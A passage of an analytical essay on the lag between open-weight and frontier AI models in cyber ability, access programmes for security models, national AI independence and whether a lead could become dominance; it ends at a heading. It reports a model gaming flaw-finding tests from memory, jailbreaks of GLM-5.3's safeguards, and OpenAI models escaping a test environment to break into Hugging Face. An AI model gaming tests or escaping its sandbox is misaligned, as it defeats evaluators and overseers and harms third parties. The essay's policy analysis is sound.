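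Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several security tests. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed the code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without understanding it. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the use of memory doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter, but it does make tests of this kind less reliable.

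The main estimates are:

| Source | Follower | What the source compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests combined | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields combined | About 6 |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Writing exploits | 4 to 5 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests combined | 6 to 7 |
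| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | All fields combined | 4 on average |

CAISI found a shorter lag in security than in general ability, and Epoch AI found the reverse, so it is unclear whether followers catch up faster in security than in other fields. The choice of test changes the measured lag by two or three months, about as much as the improvement AISI reported between 2025 and 2026. AISI used similar tests in both periods, so its trend is more believable than a comparison between rows of the table.

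A test by the company Vals showed a smaller gap but did not measure the lag in months. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated company networks, while OpenAI's best restricted model completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model.

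Meanwhile the leaders moved on to harder targets. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two newer models solved it in every completed run. A misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no human defenders opposed them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI has not announced a Zero Energy result for any open-weight model.

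### How followers catch up

To catch up, followers can use published methods, cheaper computing, distillation from stronger models, and open weights. A published method saves a follower from repeating the leader's failed experiments, as the AlphaFold 3 paper did for the teams that rebuilt the model. But the follower still needs the data, the unpublished engineering tricks and the computing for a large training run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that a leading company may keep some methods secret. It also cites research which found that many improvements in method help large training runs more than small ones, so even a published method can widen the gap.

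Cheaper computing helps everyone, including followers with a fixed budget. Fogelson and colleagues use estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.36 times as much computing, and better methods and data make each unit of computing 2.8 times as effective. Together, these increase the effective computing a dollar buys about 3.8 times a year. At that rate, matching a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $26 million in a year and $7 million in two. But the leader's costs fall at the same rate, and it can spend the savings on a bigger run.

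A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 21 months to catch up with today's leader through these savings alone, much longer than the measured lags of 4 to 7 months. Either the Chinese developers spend around half as much as the leaders on comparable training runs, or they get substantial help from elsewhere. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI, though it has also raised money from investors.

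Some of that help may come from distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. This is The Decoder's inference, not a finding by AISI or CAISI. K3 may have struggled with exploits simply because they are hard.

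If The Decoder is right, refusals protect a company's lead as well as the public. But the protection didn't last long. GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits about a month after K3 failed to. Z.ai says the model's security skills emerged during post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Z.ai could have filled the gap with reinforcement learning against a verifier, which needs no answers from a stronger model.

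A state that downloads open weights gets all of a finished model's skills at once, even if it could never have trained the model itself. It does not get the training data, the team that built the model or a promise of a successor, and it needs suitable hardware to run the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia data-centre processors, some of which the United States restricts for export. But according to Kumari, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known Chrome flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of work, with 20 minutes of attention from Anthropic's researchers. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

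Some users, such as security teams without vetted access to a closed model, may already be able to write better exploits with the open-weight GLM-5.3 than with a more capable model that refuses. AISI and CAISI compared models with the American companies' outer safeguards off, but most customers get versions that refuse to write exploits. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

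### When the gap closes and when it lasts

Fogelson and colleagues ask what happens in the long run if the leader increases its spending every year and the follower does not. Cheaper hardware and better methods increase the effective computing of both (raw computing multiplied by gains in efficiency), but the leader's grows faster. Whether the follower catches up depends on how one measures performance.

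Let P(C) be the performance that effective computing C gives. Fogelson and colleagues assume that P is smooth enough to differentiate and never falls as C rises. Both actors start with C₀. After t years the follower has aᵗC₀ and the leader has bᵗC₀, where b > a > 1. They call a measure "meek", after the biblical promise that the meek shall inherit the earth, if the gap disappears for every such a, b and C₀:

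P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Any other measure is "mighty". The gap on a mighty measure may settle at a fixed size or grow forever. Two theorems sort measures into these groups:

1. If P has an upper limit, it is meek.
2. If P has no upper limit, it is meek if and only if P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞. (This assumes that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

The first theorem holds because both actors approach the same maximum, and the leader has little room to improve once it gets close. The usual example is a percentage score on a fixed test. Some of CAISI's results are at or near the maximum, such as GLM-5.2's 98.6% and GPT-5.5's 100% on one set of school mathematics problems.

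By the second theorem, an unlimited measure must grow extraordinarily slowly for the gap to close. Taking the logarithm of bᵗC₀ and aᵗC₀ gives two quantities that grow steadily at different rates. Taking it again gives two quantities whose difference approaches log(log b / log a), which is not zero, so even log log C grows just too fast for the gap to close. An actor with 10²⁶ units of computing would need more than 10⁷⁰ to raise log log C by 1, using natural logarithms. Most unlimited measures that people use, including the length of task a model can complete, grow much faster than this.

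An example shows how the same models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose that leader and follower both fail a certain task 50% of the time, and that the error rate falls in proportion to effective computing to the power −0.154. This exponent matches Fogelson and colleagues' estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training computing. If effective computing grows 4 times a year for the follower and 20 times for the leader, then after t years

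follower's error = 0.5 × 4^(−0.154t)

leader's error = 0.5 × 20^(−0.154t)

In the last two columns of the table, the task is treated as one step in a longer job. The columns show how many steps in a row each model would have a 50% chance of completing without a mistake.

| Year | Follower succeeds | Leader succeeds | Gap in points | Follower's steps | Leader's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
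| 3 | 73.6% | 87.5% | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 82.8% | 95.0% | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 94.1% | 99.5% | 5 | 11 | 139 |

The gap on the single task peaks at nearly 14 points around year three and falls to about 5 by year ten. By then, the leader's feasible job has grown to about 12 times the length of the follower's. The growth rates of 4 and 20 are illustrative. Fogelson and colleagues' estimates imply rates of about 3.8 and 11.4, which give a peak gap of 11 points and make the leader's feasible job about 5.5 times as long as the follower's in year ten.

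The lag in months grows throughout the example, even while the gap in success shrinks. After one year the follower is about six months behind, and after two years about thirteen. By year ten it has only the computing that the leader had in the middle of year five. AISI's measured lag fell between 2025 and 2026, so the Chinese developers are not behaving like this follower. One likely reason is that their budgets are growing too. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If a university or small state with a fixed budget trained its own models, its lag in months would keep growing, but it could instead download the models that Z.ai releases.

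Secret methods would slow the follower, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on a meek measure still closes eventually as long as some progress is shared. If the leader's spending stopped growing, perhaps because its revenue no longer justified the increases, the follower would catch up sooner. Their theorems don't establish how long the gap takes to close, and a gap that lasts ten years could decide a conflict.

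### Finding flaws and winning contests

The most a model can do is find every software flaw of a particular class, so followers should get close to the leader in time. The CyberGym scores suggest that for some flaws they already have. A country worried about a known type of attack may need only a model that reliably finds the flaws it exploits, even if a rival has a better model.

A follower close to the ceiling may still be exposed, though. Suppose each country's software has 1,000 flaws, and each country fixes the ones its own model finds. At year ten's success rates, the follower misses 59 and the leader misses 5. The leader could find nearly all of the follower's 59, while the follower would probably find few of the leader's 5, which are likely to be the hardest. The follower doesn't get its own number down to 7 until year twenty, assuming nobody adds new flaws. An attacker may need only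 a few flaws, so the number missed can matter more than the percentage found.

Contests against an active opponent are different because the opponent improves as well. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. A follower with such a phone has caught up at beating people, but the phone would still lose to a stronger chess program. A common rating method gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If strength grew in line with the number of steps in the table, the leader's strength in year ten would be 139 and the follower's would be 11. Against a fixed opponent with a strength of 1, the leader would win about 99% of games and the follower about 92%. The leader would win about 92% of games against the follower.

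Fogelson and colleagues also warn about rewards that depend only on rank, such as a contract that goes entirely to the best bidder. Their theorems don't cover such rewards, because these depend on several actors' performance. The leader can keep winning the whole reward while its advantage shrinks almost to nothing. When luck affects who comes first, an actor with a small advantage should win only slightly more often, and win rates like those in the chess example describe the contest better. Attack and defence are harder still to compare, because a model may be better at writing exploits while its opponent is better at patching or detecting intruders.

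The Zero Energy results show how equal test scores can hide an advantage of this kind. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the network in every completed run, but the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. If defenders needed a day to notice an intruder and shut the network down, only the faster model would usually finish in time.

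## Who gets the strongest specialised systems first

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, a developer that restricts its strongest security model gives the users it selects a head start of about that long. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets this early access, and the US government takes part in some of the decisions. A state that can't train such models has to apply for access, wait for an open-weight equivalent, or build its own narrower system.

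### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organisations could repair important software before attackers obtained a model like Mythos Preview. All eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were American. More than 40 other organisations also received access to the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. In early June the company added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. A few undisclosed Indian organisations had access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies whose majority owners are in China.

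SecurityBrief US lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the sectors in the programme. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could do great damage if attackers got into it, and for most partners a major incident could affect more than 100 million people. Few countries have that many inhabitants, so the local company that wrote a small state's tax system would be a low priority by this standard, although the state does benefit when Microsoft fixes software it uses.

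On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for vetted security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on power grids, flight systems and similar |
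| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense Access requires proof of identity and multi-factor authentication. Red Team Access also requires an organisation to run background checks, control its staff's devices and limit outgoing network traffic. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can qualify if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A competent firm in a middle-income country could probably meet these conditions.

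Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. A foreign grid operator that wants this tier so it can stage a full attack on its own grid therefore in effect needs American approval. Most operators doing defensive work need only the first tier. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's access tiers in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multi-stage attacks. When the model ran without access to the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access isn't meant to allow attacks, so the test doesn't show how often its safeguards would block a team investigating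 a break-in.

Approval is probably a bigger obstacle than price. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 for that model's successor, about two-thirds less. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits when it launched Glasswing, and in August it promised another $35 million for securing open-source software. It runs a separate $15 million programme for American state, local and tribal governments, according to StateScoop.

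### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue members get general-purpose models without the outer filters that screen security requests, while Red members get the specialised models. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* says that Red needs separate approval. Individuals can apply for either tier, whereas Anthropic admits them only to its lowest tier. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use, and since 1 September has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. The Vanguard USA reports that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and that with GPT-6 Cyber OpenAI added more frequent check-ins from the model to the company when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

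OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. That would pay for more than 800 searches the size of OpenAI's Linux run, at $1.2 million each. The cost to OpenAI is probably lower, since it sets the price of its own tokens. The credits don't pay for anyone to review or install the patches.

Google has also limited who can use its security models. In April 2025 it offered an experimental one, Sec-Gemini v1, free to selected organisations for research. Its own researchers run Big Sleep, an agent that searches for software flaws. In July 2025 Big Sleep found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in SQLite, a widely used database engine. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the discovery came in time for the flaw to be patched before anyone exploited it. SQLite's users could therefore benefit without having access to Big Sleep.

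### The complaint from vetted defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in August. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch in November that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

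Even without its outer filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all the advanced security requests in OpenAI's test. A Blue member who needs a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious must apply for Red or use an open-weight model. Attackers don't face this delay, because simple techniques usually get past the safeguards on GLM-5.3.

Blue was more useful for giving defenders access to frontier models during an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident, and that Blue fixes this. He adds that the most important controls, such as limits on what an agent can reach, belong in the defender's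 own network.

Anthropic's main approach is to give more people the results of Claude Mythos 5 without giving them the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. If a product runs Mythos in the background and returns only a list of patches, a customer can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's own code scanner works this way. OpenAI is also putting its models into security companies' products, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

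This seems to work well for a hospital that wants its software repaired, but it does little for a penetration tester, whose job is to produce attacks. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers prompt the model themselves, so security companies can't simply resell the full capability.

Neither company can preserve the head start for long. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some partners. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The partners therefore had a head start of about four months, and finding a flaw in that time helped only if they also repaired it.

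### States that depend on foreign models

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all of the top fifty foundation models. Other states mostly rent access, and in June 2026 they learned how easily they could lose it.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The foreign organisations that had joined Glasswing in early June presumably lost Mythos within a fortnight of joining. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International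 users got the more widely used model back on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

The argument that narrow systems spread power assumes that a state can keep its system during a confrontation with the leading state. In June, allies lost access without any confrontation. The episode may have been an aberration, since Washington relaxed the order within weeks and American developers depend on foreign revenue. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, and that an executive order in June created a standing review of frontier models before release. Their argument is convincing about the legal power, but it's harder to know how often a government would use it against allies.

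They compare the problem to satellite navigation. Because the United States could cut off GPS in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. But a navigation satellite remains useful for many years, whereas a frontier model may fall behind within months. The cost of the largest training runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, if the largest run costs $100 million today, matching the largest run two years from now would cost more than $1.2 billion.

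Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states should buy cheaper forms of independence instead:

| What the state buys | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres, running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A supplier or foreign government cutting off access |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit the systems | Modest | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
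| Open-weight models with further training for a local language or field | Under $10 million per model | Developers ignoring local needs |
| Model testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use a model |

A government that has a model's weights still needs the means to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for running Kimi K3. At $40,000 each, these would cost about $2.6 million, which almost any government could afford. But a national service would need many such clusters, along with staff, power and a backup site.

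### What a national system could replace

Woodward and Rogoyski leave narrow AI outside the scope of their paper, so their pessimism about catching up applies to general-purpose models. A national weather model, protein model or drone guidance system can replace a foreign one almost completely, as long as data and parts remain available. In cybersecurity the replacement is only partial, because a frontier model is probably needed to find the remaining vulnerabilities in heavily searched software, though not to sort alerts, review code or decide which patches to install first. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a trailing capability guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't match the leaders.

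Open-weight models also carry political risks. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. An association representing 179 founders and member companies objected. So did a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, which argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. China could also stop its companies from releasing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights locally and regularly practise switching to them. A stored model will keep working through a cut-off, but it will fall further behind newer models each month.

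Britain has followed roughly this approach. It committed £2 billion to expand public computing for AI twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of calculations per second) within a year of the plan's launch. A £500 million programme backs domestic AI companies, and a group of British firms was due to release an open-weight national model in late 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute can test frontier models that no British-owned company could build. Yet British users lost access in June along with everyone else. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer behind much of Britain's effort, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

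The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt computing campus. In exchange, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It has far more computing capacity planned than Britain does, but the US government has a say in how it uses the chips.

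States that pool their money can still end up with fewer processors than a single company. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion and build four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each. Five centres would have about 500,000 in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2, the data centre of the American company SpaceXAI. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a state with little money to get more protection per pound from basic security work, such as patching and managing passwords, than from training a model.

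### Putting defence first

The access programmes put an older idea, differential technological development, into practice. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. A government could do this by funding defensive research, or by asking a developer to delay a release until a fix is ready. The order matters greatly if Richard Danzig is right that the first mover in AI-enabled cyber operations could gain a large advantage.

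The main difficulty is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. Some technologies clearly favour defence, such as memory-safe languages, machine-checked proofs and better screening of DNA orders. But a model that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it, and flaw-finding is where AI has recently made some of its most striking progress. For such models, the best available method may be to control who gets them first, as Glasswing does.

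Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, dislikes giving anyone the power to decide who deserves protection. In 2023 he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which favours technologies that people can use to protect themselves without an authority's approval, such as encryption, air filtration and open-source security tools. Glasswing also favours defence, but under it one company chooses the defenders.

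Open tools also reach attackers, but attackers already have GLM-5.3, so closing off defensive tools now might mainly hold back defenders. Society may also fail to build its defences fast enough if the leader's AI improves very quickly, a risk Buterin takes seriously. In 2025 he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's AI computing by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies, which would have to approve all the chips or none. This would stop the bodies from favouring one country, but it would still give a few institutions enormous power.

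### Delaying access or denying it

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that keeping dangerous AI abilities from spreading is the wrong goal. The first model with a new ability is expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, so preventing others from getting it would require controls on more and more people with ever smaller computers. She wants societies to prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a frontier model first reaching an ability and that ability becoming widespread.

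Suppose a country has a five-month buffer before attackers get an equivalent model. It needs two months to find and confirm the flaws in its main systems, one to write patches and one to install them, so it finishes with a month to spare. If writing the patches takes three months instead, attackers get the model a month before the country is ready.

Some harms are much harder to prepare for. No country could redesign its hospitals and stockpile vaccines against unknown viruses in five months. A defender of Toner's approach can answer that temporary restrictions can lengthen the buffer, and that permanent ones become less realistic as computing gets cheaper. This seems right for software, but for biology the buffer may be too short to be much use, which strengthens the case for denial.

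*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025, compares advanced AI chips to the material for nuclear weapons and proposes that governments track where the chips are and license their export. Developers would protect their models' parameters from theft and add safeguards against misuse. These measures are mainly meant to keep catastrophic abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, while the strategy relies on deterrence to deal with rival states.

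The comparison with uranium is weak in one respect, because AI models can be downloaded. Export controls can't recall GLM-5.3, and the June 2026 order affected allied companies, not terrorists. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that controls don't need to be perfect. Most would-be attackers have little money or skill, so even a modest obstacle may stop many of them, and the most dangerous biological capabilities may not have spread yet.

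In the first months after a new ability appears, Toner and supporters of nonproliferation would take much the same steps, restricting access and protecting the model's parameters. Once others can match the ability, Toner would rely on the defences built in the meantime, while supporters of nonproliferation would keep trying to limit who has it.

### Tools instead of general AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let developers build strong tools that lack at least one of these. He proposes strict legal liability for systems that combine all three, and a limit of 10²⁷ operations on any training run. OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 GPUs. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach that limit in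 about 116 days, so Astra may already be close to it.

One objection to developing narrow AI first is that many of the best specialised tools come from frontier models, as GPT-6 Cyber did from Astra. If general-purpose models stopped improving, these tools would soon improve more slowly. The fees that security customers pay through the access programmes also help fund the next general-purpose model.

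Aguirre's supporters can reasonably reply that domain-built systems such as AlphaFold don't need a frontier language model, and that developers could keep improving harnesses and specialised training for existing models. More importantly, a defender needs a model that can keep up with the attackers' models, so if those stopped improving too, GPT-6 Cyber might be good enough for a long time.

The second reply works only if everyone obeys the ceiling, including states with reason to cheat. The ceiling would also have to fall over time. If methods and data keep improving 2.8-fold a year, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, then after three years a training run at the same ceiling would be equivalent to one about 22 times as large today. Lowering the ceiling to compensate would also limit the general-purpose models that toolmakers can start from.

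## How a lead in AI could become dominance, and whether narrow systems prevent it

No government has adopted a ceiling like the one Aguirre proposes, so the leader will probably keep improving its general-purpose models while followers rely on narrow systems and older models. The leader could dominate the rest if four premises hold:

1. It gets far enough ahead in AI.
2. It turns that lead into military, cyber or economic means.
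3. It uses those means before others can respond.
4. It keeps its position afterwards.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. Narrow systems do little to undermine the first, because owning drones and a flaw-finding system doesn't slow anyone else's research. If narrow systems prevent dominance, they do so mainly by making the second and third premises false.

### The path from a lead to dominance

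Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought a head start of months could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, if its system became far better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking in that time. The speed of this change matters as much as the length of the head start. A project two months ahead of its nearest rival would finish before the rival began if the change took two weeks, but if it took ten years, the two would go through nearly all of it at the same time. Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, a world with a single highest decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

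The second premise covers several different advantages. Hendrycks and colleagues separate "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still work. Deterrence would fail against a state with a strategic monopoly, so only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, so subnuclear dominance could be almost as bad for them.

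In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Coates, whom Patell and Guest cite, concludes that a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely even if only one country has powerful AI, because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

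RAND's "wonder weapon" problem is a more specific form of the second premise. Mitre's example is the splendid first cyber strike, which would have to disable the victim's ability to strike back in cyberspace. Such a weapon could be a narrow system, but general AI would provide the ability to develop it well before anyone else knew it was possible.

The attack would have to reach every network from which the victim could retaliate, and some of those may not be connected to the internet. Weisiger argues that no AI could reliably cross such an air gap. The Stuxnet worm did reach isolated machines at an Iranian nuclear plant in the late 2000s, probably on USB drives. But an attacker that depends on someone carrying a drive inside can't count on disabling every network at a chosen time, even if it can do a lot of damage over several years.

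An economic route would be slower. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect national power to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them, because AI turns capital into labour. A country that produced more than half of the world's output could probably win by ordinary military means. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output and AI lets its economy grow by 20% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would reach half in just over seven years, and everyone would see it coming. If its economy doubled every year, that would take only about 20 months.

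The early nuclear era is a counterexample to the third premise. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not use that monopoly to impose its will on the world. It had only around 50 bombs in 1948, it was tired of war, and nobody could be sure that bombing would make the Soviet Union give in. Whoever leads in AI might be just as reluctant to use their advantage, or just as unsure that it would work.

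Rivals may also act first. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would sabotage an AI project that threatened them, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Patell and Guest add that a state might take extreme preventive action merely because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible. The leader therefore has to protect its project, or hide how well it is going, until it can turn its lead into a usable advantage.

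The usual argument for the fourth premise is that the leader would use its advantage to stop every other AI programme, by threats or by force, as Amadori and colleagues describe. Weisiger doubts that military superiority turns so easily into political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not because it lacked military capacity.

These two claims are about different tasks. A leader could find and disable large data centres without governing the country around them, so it might be able to stop rivals from training new frontier models. It would have much more trouble removing the narrow systems they already had. A drone's guidance module runs without a network, and an open-weight model can be stored on a disk in any office. Narrow systems might therefore make a country very hard to occupy even after it had lost any chance of catching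 up.

### The case that narrow systems block it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that slightly weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest arrives. People can usually build a worse version of something first, and a slightly worse general AI would have almost as large an effect as a better one. Specifically, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output currently takes more than 20 years to double.

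If Christiano is right, the leader's newest system will face opponents who already use something almost as good. He accepted that a powerful general AI introduced into the world of 2018 would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage. So whether an AI system can give its owner dominance depends on what everyone else has when it appears.

One objection is that small differences in intelligence can have enormous effects. Human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI as useful as possible. Progress in finding software flaws has fitted his view fairly well so far. Each generation of models was useful before the next arrived, and defenders had months of practice with weaker models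 before Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber. But he named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern, and people who worry about wonder weapons have that precedent in mind. His "slow" transition would also take only a few years.

Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether the strongest AI would be a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs some task. His talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, explains how this would come about. Research and development consists of tasks, which AI can automate one at a time. Automated research then improves technology, including AI, until services exist for anything people want done, including developing new services. The collection has general intelligence, though no single agent in it needs to.

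In the world Drexler describes, one machine might never suddenly become able to do everything, and many countries could buy or build the services they needed. But Drexler focuses on how AI is organised and says little about who owns it. If one company owned the service that develops other services, it could be as dominant as the owner of a single superintelligent agent. One language model now does thousands of different jobs, and Drexler has said that he did not anticipate the course language models took, though he thinks his framework still fits.

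Hardening targets limits how much an attacker gains from extra ability. In the earlier example, where defenders fix 900 of 1,000 flaws, an attacker who finds 300 has about 30 left to use, and one who finds all 1,000 has 100. If the defenders fix 990, those numbers fall to about 3 and 10. But hardening works only against the kinds of flaw that defenders know how to look for. A leader that discovered a new method of attack would be searching for flaws that nobody had started to fix.

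Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, thinks that moving first in cyberspace gives an advantage that is "significant but perishable". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he says a state can use this advantage to repair its own systems before others attack them, or to plant exploits in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. Repaired flaws stay repaired, so the benefit of repairs lasts longer than planted access, which disappears as the opponent updates its software and replaces its machines.

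Suppose the leader has secret access to 100 important systems, needs at least 60 of them for a crippling attack, and loses access to 10% of the remaining systems each month. It has about 66 left after four months and about 59 after five, so it must strike within roughly four months, keep breaking in, or give up the plan. A follower that patches quickly shortens this period. This mostly helps the follower, but a leader that sees its advantage shrinking may also feel pressure to use it.

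Danzig also expects AI to be "spiky", improving quickly at some things and slowly at others. He compares waiting for a general AI that sweeps everything aside to waiting for the Messiah. If progress is spiky, a follower may be close behind in one field even when far behind overall. It may need to succeed in only one, because a single surviving means of retaliation can be enough to deter an attack. If the follower has three independent means of retaliation, and the leader has an 80% chance of disabling each, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Most leaders would not start a war on those odds, provided that the surviving means really could do unacceptable harm. A nuclear power easily meets this condition, but a small state whose only means are drones and cyberattacks may not.

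### The case that they do not

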